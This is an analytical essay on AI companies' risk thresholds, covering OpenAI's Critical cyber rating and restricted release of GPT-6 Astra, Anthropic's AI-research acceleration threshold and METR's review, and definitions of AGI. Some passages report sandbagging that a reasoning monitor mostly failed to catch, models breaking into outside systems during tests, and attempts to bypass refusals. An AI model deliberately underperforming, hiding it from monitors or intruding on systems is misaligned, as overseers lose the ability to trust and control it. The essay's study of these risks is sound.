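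OpenAI could reply that it had not broken its rule. Until 1 September it had only failed to rule out Critical capability. On that day it announced both that Astra had met the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so on this reading the rule never required a halt. But OpenAI controls both decisions. If a company formally declares that a model has met the threshold only when its safeguards are ready, a rule that requires a halt until they are ready will never take effect.

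OpenAI's framework partly guards against this by also requiring extra safeguards during development for models that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level. However, OpenAI had set out in the framework what a High standard would contain, but not a Critical one. Critics could therefore see which safeguards OpenAI added in August but could not check them against a standard written beforehand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally didn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and that criticism applies here too.

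The wording of a response can also have legal consequences. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI then released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI disputes the group's reading of the framework.

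### Release with restricted access

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had strengthened its protections against misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI had planned for scenarios such as an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

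OpenAI first gave the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked for a working demonstration of an exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The finding that Astra is Critical therefore describes what the model can do, while OpenAI's case for releasing it depends largely on keeping that ability from most users.

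Even rare failures of those limits can matter. In a test with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so OpenAI also uses separate monitors and can restrict or ban accounts. Four outside companies searched for ways past the combined protections and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new ways past them, which it then worked to block.

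OpenAI also conceded that the protections would sometimes stop harmless tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that they would prevent some organisations from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that the same abilities would make attackers more effective if the company released them without safeguards.

OpenAI presents Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. In one experiment, testers told each model to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this without being told to, though it hasn't reported Astra doing so.

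Hidden underperformance could not have led to a false finding that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity, because a model can't produce a working exploit by doing badly. Underperformance matters more for findings that a model is below a threshold, such as OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September that OpenAI had decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" set by its safety standards.

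### The same evidence under other companies' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found broad agreement on two concerns: models that help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks alone. But the wordings it collected in February 2026 differ enough that Astra's results would settle some thresholds and not others:

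| Company | What counts, condensed | Do Astra's published results settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | probably: finding new chains of zero-day exploits is one of Anthropic's examples |
| Google DeepMind | enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | no: this also requires estimates of attackers and damage |
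| Amazon | material help that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use | mostly, although the browser and operating-system tests did not measure help to such a person |
| Meta, one of three outcomes | finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | partly: this also depends on how fast defenders work |

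Anthropic's wording is broader than OpenAI's Critical threshold because it doesn't require the target to be hardened or the model to work alone. A model that greatly helped an expert could therefore qualify. The word "significantly" leaves Anthropic to decide how much help is enough. Anthropic also rewrote its policy that February to put more weight on overall arguments about risk.

That approach can lead to a different response from OpenAI's. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The claim was bold because, as the article also reported, Anthropic had recently found evidence that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests.

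Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a limit on risk than on capability. Two teams could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold, if one expects many attackers to use it and the other expects defenders to fix the flaws quickly. The threshold has the advantage of being defined directly in terms of harm, but testing the model alone cannot show whether it has been crossed.

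Most companies' thresholds focus on attackers with little skill. The Forum points out that companies generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use a model, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Such groups gain less from basic instruction than novices, but they could gain a great deal from a model that finds zero-days within hours. OpenAI covers this case at the Critical level, which depends on what the model can do, regardless of who is using it.

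## Thresholds for speeding up AI research

Companies set a threshold for faster AI research because, although it injures nobody by itself, it shortens the time they have to prepare for every other danger. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would give about 15 months' warning at the normal pace assumed earlier. At twice that pace, the warning would shrink to less than eight months, and at five times that pace, to about three. Neither is long enough for another laboratory study like the Active Site trial.

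Anthropic warns in its current policy that automated AI research could speed up progress until all the other threats "develop very quickly". OpenAI also worries that if new abilities appear faster than its staff can find and contain the accompanying risks, people might lose control of the system itself.

The usual safeguards against misuse don't fit the danger of faster AI research. A company can train a model to refuse a stranger who asks for help with a weapon, but the company itself is the user who wants help with AI research. It can still protect the model from theft, monitor what the model does inside the company, or slow down its research. It also has to measure the pace of that research, mostly with data that nobody else has.

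### How OpenAI and Anthropic define the line

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI does not say how much faster a researcher with such an assistant would work, so testers have no figure to compare a model's effect with. OpenAI treats the level as a milestone by which it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that it will need at the Critical level.

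OpenAI defines the Critical level as recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI research, and accepts either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The company must also be able to sustain the faster pace for several months.

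The lagging indicator would come very late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would produce about three model generations before it met the condition, which is more than a year of progress at the 2024 pace. The leading indicator could come in time, but OpenAI doesn't say how to recognise a superhuman research scientist.

Anthropic's threshold formally covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which probably suits its models best. It also accepts either of two conditions:

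| Threshold | What meets it | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | help equal to a strong mid-career research engineer for every researcher | security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in one fifth of the 2024 time for several months | halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| Anthropic, replacement | models that could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | monitoring, security research, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |
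| Anthropic, acceleration | a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | the same |

The acceleration condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Finally, it must seem likely that a continuation of the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

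Anthropic's threshold is much easier to reach than OpenAI's. A company that progressed at three times its old rate for a year would be well past Anthropic's threshold but still short of OpenAI's lagging indicator.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much training compute as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of compute. Its effective compute then grows ninefold. It is tempting to think that twice the progress would be 18-fold growth. But Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two normal years of progress in one, and growth multiplies from year to year:

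$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 9^2 = 81.$$

If progress normally grows 9-fold a year, 18-fold growth is only about 1.3 normal years of progress, since $9^{1.32} \approx 18$. A company that doubled the growth factor instead of squaring it would announce that the pace of its progress had doubled when it had risen by about a third.

Doubling researchers' productivity is a much weaker claim. Researchers improve the algorithms, but they don't make the company's chips arrive faster. If compute still grows threefold in the example, then 81-fold growth requires the algorithms to improve 27-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, because $3^3 = 27$.

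Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes more than three times the labour, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute for experiments}}$$

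With the same computers, tripling the speed of research requires nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, puts the range at four to nine times, and closer to ten once researchers have used up the easy ideas. A tenfold uplift is like giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes, rather than nine new colleagues, who would get in one another's way.

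In the same model, if AI only doubles researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress runs $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as fast. Effective compute then grows about 14-fold in a year instead of ninefold, so overall progress is only about 20% faster. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on a discussion forum, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is only one of the inputs.

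The amount of code merged is an even less direct measure of AI progress than researchers' output. In a note that other METR staff dispute, Kwa (2026) considered a report that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's models all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. A company could therefore merge eight times as much code and double its research output while making progress 20% faster.

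The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later explained that people could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in overall capabilities or researchers' productivity. On 2 April it reworded the definition to make clear that it meant the rate of progress. It said the change didn't significantly alter the policy's substance, which is fair if that was always the intended meaning. But for readers who had assumed it meant productivity, the threshold rose from about 1.2 times the normal pace of progress to twice the normal pace.

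### The missing baseline

A company cannot observe how fast it would have moved without AI, which it needs to know to tell whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. It can use its own past as a substitute, but progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length, and AI was doing little AI research then. A company that compared itself with the years before 2024 could therefore find a near doubling that automation did not cause. For this reason, Anthropic's requirement to beat the fastest earlier period of progress is sensible.

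A cleaner method is a controlled experiment in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Its second attempt was less reliable. METR (2026) explained that it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part and which tasks they did. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not tell how long a single task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

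Companies can also ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work, but a person who finishes tasks faster may not be producing more value. A developer might use AI to build ten charts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make. In a survey in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about value to the respondent's team. But respondents still had to guess what they would have done that week without AI, and people are poor at guessing this.

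Anthropic had depended partly on such guesses. Its earlier policy had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic had trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold, and it called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had prepared for this difficulty at the launch of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 along with its February statement.

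METR was not convinced by the wider case about automated research in Anthropic's risk report that month. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including an internal staff survey. METR (2026) said the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

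The current policy has no separate threshold for entry-level work. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter responses. That would help, because the policy now has no threshold that requires action between ordinary coding help and a doubling of all progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR made the most thorough attempt so far to measure the acceleration. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be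 surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate includes unreleased models, and an earlier one without the newest internal models was about 1.7 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

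METR's baseline seems fair. It begins just before the jump that Epoch AI found in April 2024, so METR compared Anthropic with a period when progress was already fast. A slower baseline would have made the acceleration look greater.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports, however, that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. In the first case, the real acceleration would be smaller than it appears. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, and nobody knows how well gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to messier work.

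METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level. This would still satisfy the attribution part of Anthropic's definition, which requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

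Cotra's model provides a rough check on the guess. In the example with equal growth in compute and algorithms, AI that tripled researchers' output would speed up overall progress by less than 1.4 times. A speed-up of 1.7 times would require about a sixfold uplift in their output. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which she finds surprisingly consistent with the measured acceleration. But METR had criticised estimates of this kind in May, which makes the agreement less convincing. If the true uplift is twofold or threefold, either something besides AI labour is driving much of the speed-up or the index overstates it.

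METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. Research can therefore accelerate greatly without the full automation in OpenAI's Critical definition, and a company that watched only for full automation would have missed this acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. The terms of access let Anthropic redact any non-public information and let METR disclose that it had done so. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing methods for faster AI research would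 worsen the danger that the threshold is about. But readers still have to trust METR about the redacted evidence that persuaded it, including most of the case for crediting AI.

### "Observe or expect"

By the summer, Anthropic's own figures were close to the threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the report implied a factor of 1.97.

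In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 instead of 2 means 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for any available measurement to detect. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

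Anthropic then changed its position within about two weeks. The changes appear in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced them through three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. An amended version of the prospectus also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
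- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said that it had not based this on what it had observed from current models.

A day before the last of these, Anthropic published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible only because the definition includes the words "or expect". If it had said only "observe", Anthropic would, by its own account, still have been below the threshold in November.

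Cotra disagrees with that account and reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading of a central estimate of about two. But someone who wanted strong evidence of at least a doubling could reject that conclusion because the lower end of the confidence interval is 1.5. Under an observation-only rule, then, the answer would have depended on how sure Anthropic had to be, which its policy doesn't specify.

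Allowing for expectations gives a company earlier warning. Benchmark scores reflect the research that produced existing models, so by the time they reveal a faster trend, the next models are well under way. If a company needs six months of scores to confirm that its rate of progress has doubled, it will have made a normal year's progress in the meantime and used up warning time that the rule was meant to preserve.

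But "expect" has no date or probability attached. A company that foresaw a doubling ten years from now would meet the literal wording today, and one that preferred not to cross the threshold could decline to forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic kept it from describing them. A better definition would specify something like a 50% chance that the rate doubles within the next year. Outsiders could then at least check the forecast when the year was over.

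Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its outside bounty hunters do. At least one independent expert must review its reports on this work. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, long before November.

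Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry at this threshold, but doesn't promise to follow them alone. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither a top-tier state nor the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does make a narrower promise, to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. That promise may now become relevant, because Anthropic intends this threshold to reflect what it means by "highly capable". But the November finding was about models that Anthropic expects to have, and in the prospectus it said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

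### Google DeepMind's account of its progress

In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and said it contributed to faster releases. The newspaper describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. OpenAI uses the term for fully automated research, which goes much further.

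*My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Google DeepMind's speed-up was much lower than its rivals' because its models were worse at coding and research, unless most of its staff were using Anthropic's models.

Kavukcuoglu's statement and that guess could both be right. New ideas get harder to find, so a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving its models at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in progress without having accelerated it. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either, because a company can release twice as many models that each improve half as much. Anthropic's definition is based on the pace of improvement, observed or expected, and calling AI a major factor doesn't quantify that pace.

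## Definitions of transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

A company that monitors biology, hacking and AI research separately could miss a danger outside all three. Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are broader terms for systems that would affect almost everything at once. Forecasters use both terms, and AI companies use AGI to describe what they are trying to build. People usually define transformative AI by its effect on the world and AGI by what the system can do, and this difference largely determines whether a term can work as a threshold.

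### Definitions by effect

Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids arguments about whether a machine thinks as people do. A system that was excellent at research but very poor at conversation could still qualify.

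Revolutions are hard to measure, so forecasters often substitute economic growth. Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), called growth explosive if the world's total output rises by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At a growth rate $g$, output doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. That is about 23 years at 3% and about 2.6 years at 30%. In the 23 years that the world economy now needs to double, it would instead grow roughly 470-fold.

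Davidson argues for taking this seriously because AI could restore a feedback loop between output and ideas. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI can do the work of researchers, more output could pay for more AI research, which would raise output again, and growth could keep accelerating. The main objection is that a few essential tasks that AI can't do, or can't do quickly, would limit overall growth.

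Observers can usually confirm that such a definition has been met only after the event. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that Britain's economy grew by only about 1% to 2% a year between 1780 and 1830, so someone watching the figures during the Industrial Revolution would have seen little sign of a revolution. Faster growth would show up sooner, but a single year's figure can mislead. Irish output, for example, rose by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets such as patents there. Cautious confirmation would therefore take several years of data, and after three years of 30% growth the world economy would be 2.2 times its original size. A safeguard triggered by this evidence would come too late, as would one tied to OpenAI's lagging indicator for automated research.

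A definition based on economic growth can also exclude AI systems that cause the worst outcomes. A system that caused a catastrophe might shrink the economy and never meet Davidson's condition, though it could easily meet Karnofsky's.

These definitions can still be useful for forecasting, because someone planning a career or a research budget wants to know when the world will change and doesn't need the forecast to trigger anything. Karnofsky also gave more concrete conditions, including AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. A tester could start checking that condition before anybody lost a job, because it describes an ability.

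### Definitions by ability

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system might be smarter than people at every intellectual task, and so meet the second definition, but still fail the charter's because so much paid work is physical. The charter also doesn't specify whether to count "most" work by jobs, hours or wages.

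*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced a single threshold with a scale. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system matches at least the median skilled adult, an Expert the top 10%, and a Virtuoso the top 1%, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The paper rated generality separately, so AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was Superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only Emerging.

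"Levels of AGI" classifies systems by what they can do rather than what people have deployed them to do, because laws or public reluctance can keep a capable system out of use. The definition can therefore be applied before a system's effects appear. But the paper leaves the tests for others to build, and without them, two people can place the same model at different levels.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and provides a method for scoring AI systems against that definition. The method uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide ability into ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics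 and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

The total score can overstate how useful a system is. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory storage would score 90%, although the paper acknowledges that it would have something like amnesia. To an employer, it would be much less than 90% as useful as a human employee. The paper also warns that developers can disguise a gap, for example by giving a model a very long text to reread in place of memory.

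A model's AGI score doesn't establish how dangerous it is. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that could engineer a pandemic or wage cyberwarfare as distinct from AGI. A model with poor memory and no ability to process audio might still be excellent at hacking. A company that waited for AGI before applying safeguards could therefore act too late, even if everyone agreed on the definition.

### How forecasters make the terms resolvable

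Forecasting sites score people on accuracy, so each question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide its answer. A good question specifies what must be observed, the deadline, and the person or source relied on for the answer.

Forecasts of advanced AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, they gave 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

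The forecasting site Metaculus has a well-known question about when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system must be able to:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges that it is human;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
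- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of it, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so a developer can't bolt four specialised programs together.

A model could do all this and still keep nothing after a session ends. It could work out the game in one long session, but it would forget the game by the next morning and could never learn a job over several months. The question would resolve yes, although most people would hesitate to call the model general. That is fair for a question about weak generality, but people who quote the forecast often drop the word "weak".

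The criteria can also fail by excluding a capable model. A model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a literal reading of the criteria would disqualify GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best figure of 240.

Question writers can let a judge consider the spirit of the question, but this makes the judge's decisions harder to predict. A definition that is good enough for Metaculus, where a bad resolution loses somebody points, may not be good enough for a safety threshold, because the party applying the threshold may also be the one that benefits from a loophole.

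### "Welcome to the AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company says the model likely marks the onset of AGI, and gave the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described the claim as Brockman's personal belief, with users left to decide whether Astra qualifies, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. The launch page doesn't make the claim. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* relays, from another reporter, Brockman's remark that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing".

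The definition came from the charter, but most of the evidence was about something else. Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports a score of 99.9%. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The best older model in OpenAI's own comparison scored 30.2%.

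Astra scored 99.9% with a harness, the software around a model, that preserved its reasoning between requests. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasized this gap. The criticism goes too far if it implies that the higher score is fake, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI says its settings don't specifically target the benchmark. But anyone making a claim about AGI should specify whether it concerns the model alone or the model with its software, since the harness can change the score this much.

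ARC Prize considered the result meaningful progress but didn't claim that Astra was AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. One reason, R&D World reports, is that the test environments are bounded and deterministic, while real work is open-ended. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

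Both objections are that this evidence doesn't fit the definition, and both could hold even if Astra is very capable. Under the charter's definition, a system must outperform humans at most paid work, and testing that would take a broad sample of jobs and human results for comparison. OpenAI's launch page has some relevant numbers, including 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is listed under professional work. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures don't show whether Astra outperforms people.

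Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* partly agrees with Marcus, but accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the ten-part definition described above, but then argued from a separate list of ten requirements, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. That complaint seems fair, because critics can hold companies to a definition only if they keep to it themselves.

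The AGI label also had little practical effect on safety. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking functions because of its Critical cyber rating, and would have had the same reasons to do so without any mention of AGI. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and notes that OpenAI and Microsoft never agreed on a definition, although it was a key part of their contract.

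### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a limit on general AI ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that there should be "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

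As a gauge, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its chief scientist had made the case a week earlier: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most new abilities come from one simple process, training a model to predict a vast amount of text, so developers should track how well that process is going. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

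$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of Pachocki's figures. Assuming natural logarithms, each converts into the probability that the model typically (as a geometric mean) gave to the token that actually came next:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
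|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The difference between GPT-4 and a research mathematician can look as small as a rise from 40% to 47% on this gauge. The gauge doesn't mark where danger begins, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear next either, but he treats this ignorance as a reason to use the gauge. Developers may not be testing for the next dangerous ability, but they can still notice that a model predicts better than any before it and examine it more carefully. This is a real advantage over a list of known threats.

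Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models have the same total log-loss of 90 on a passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second appears to have reached Pachocki's range, though it predicts no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments aren't hard. A shared limit would also need a shared test text. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code, which its competitors presumably can't use.

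A more serious problem is that perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and does not capture what developers add afterwards. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length and use tools. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test data are limited.

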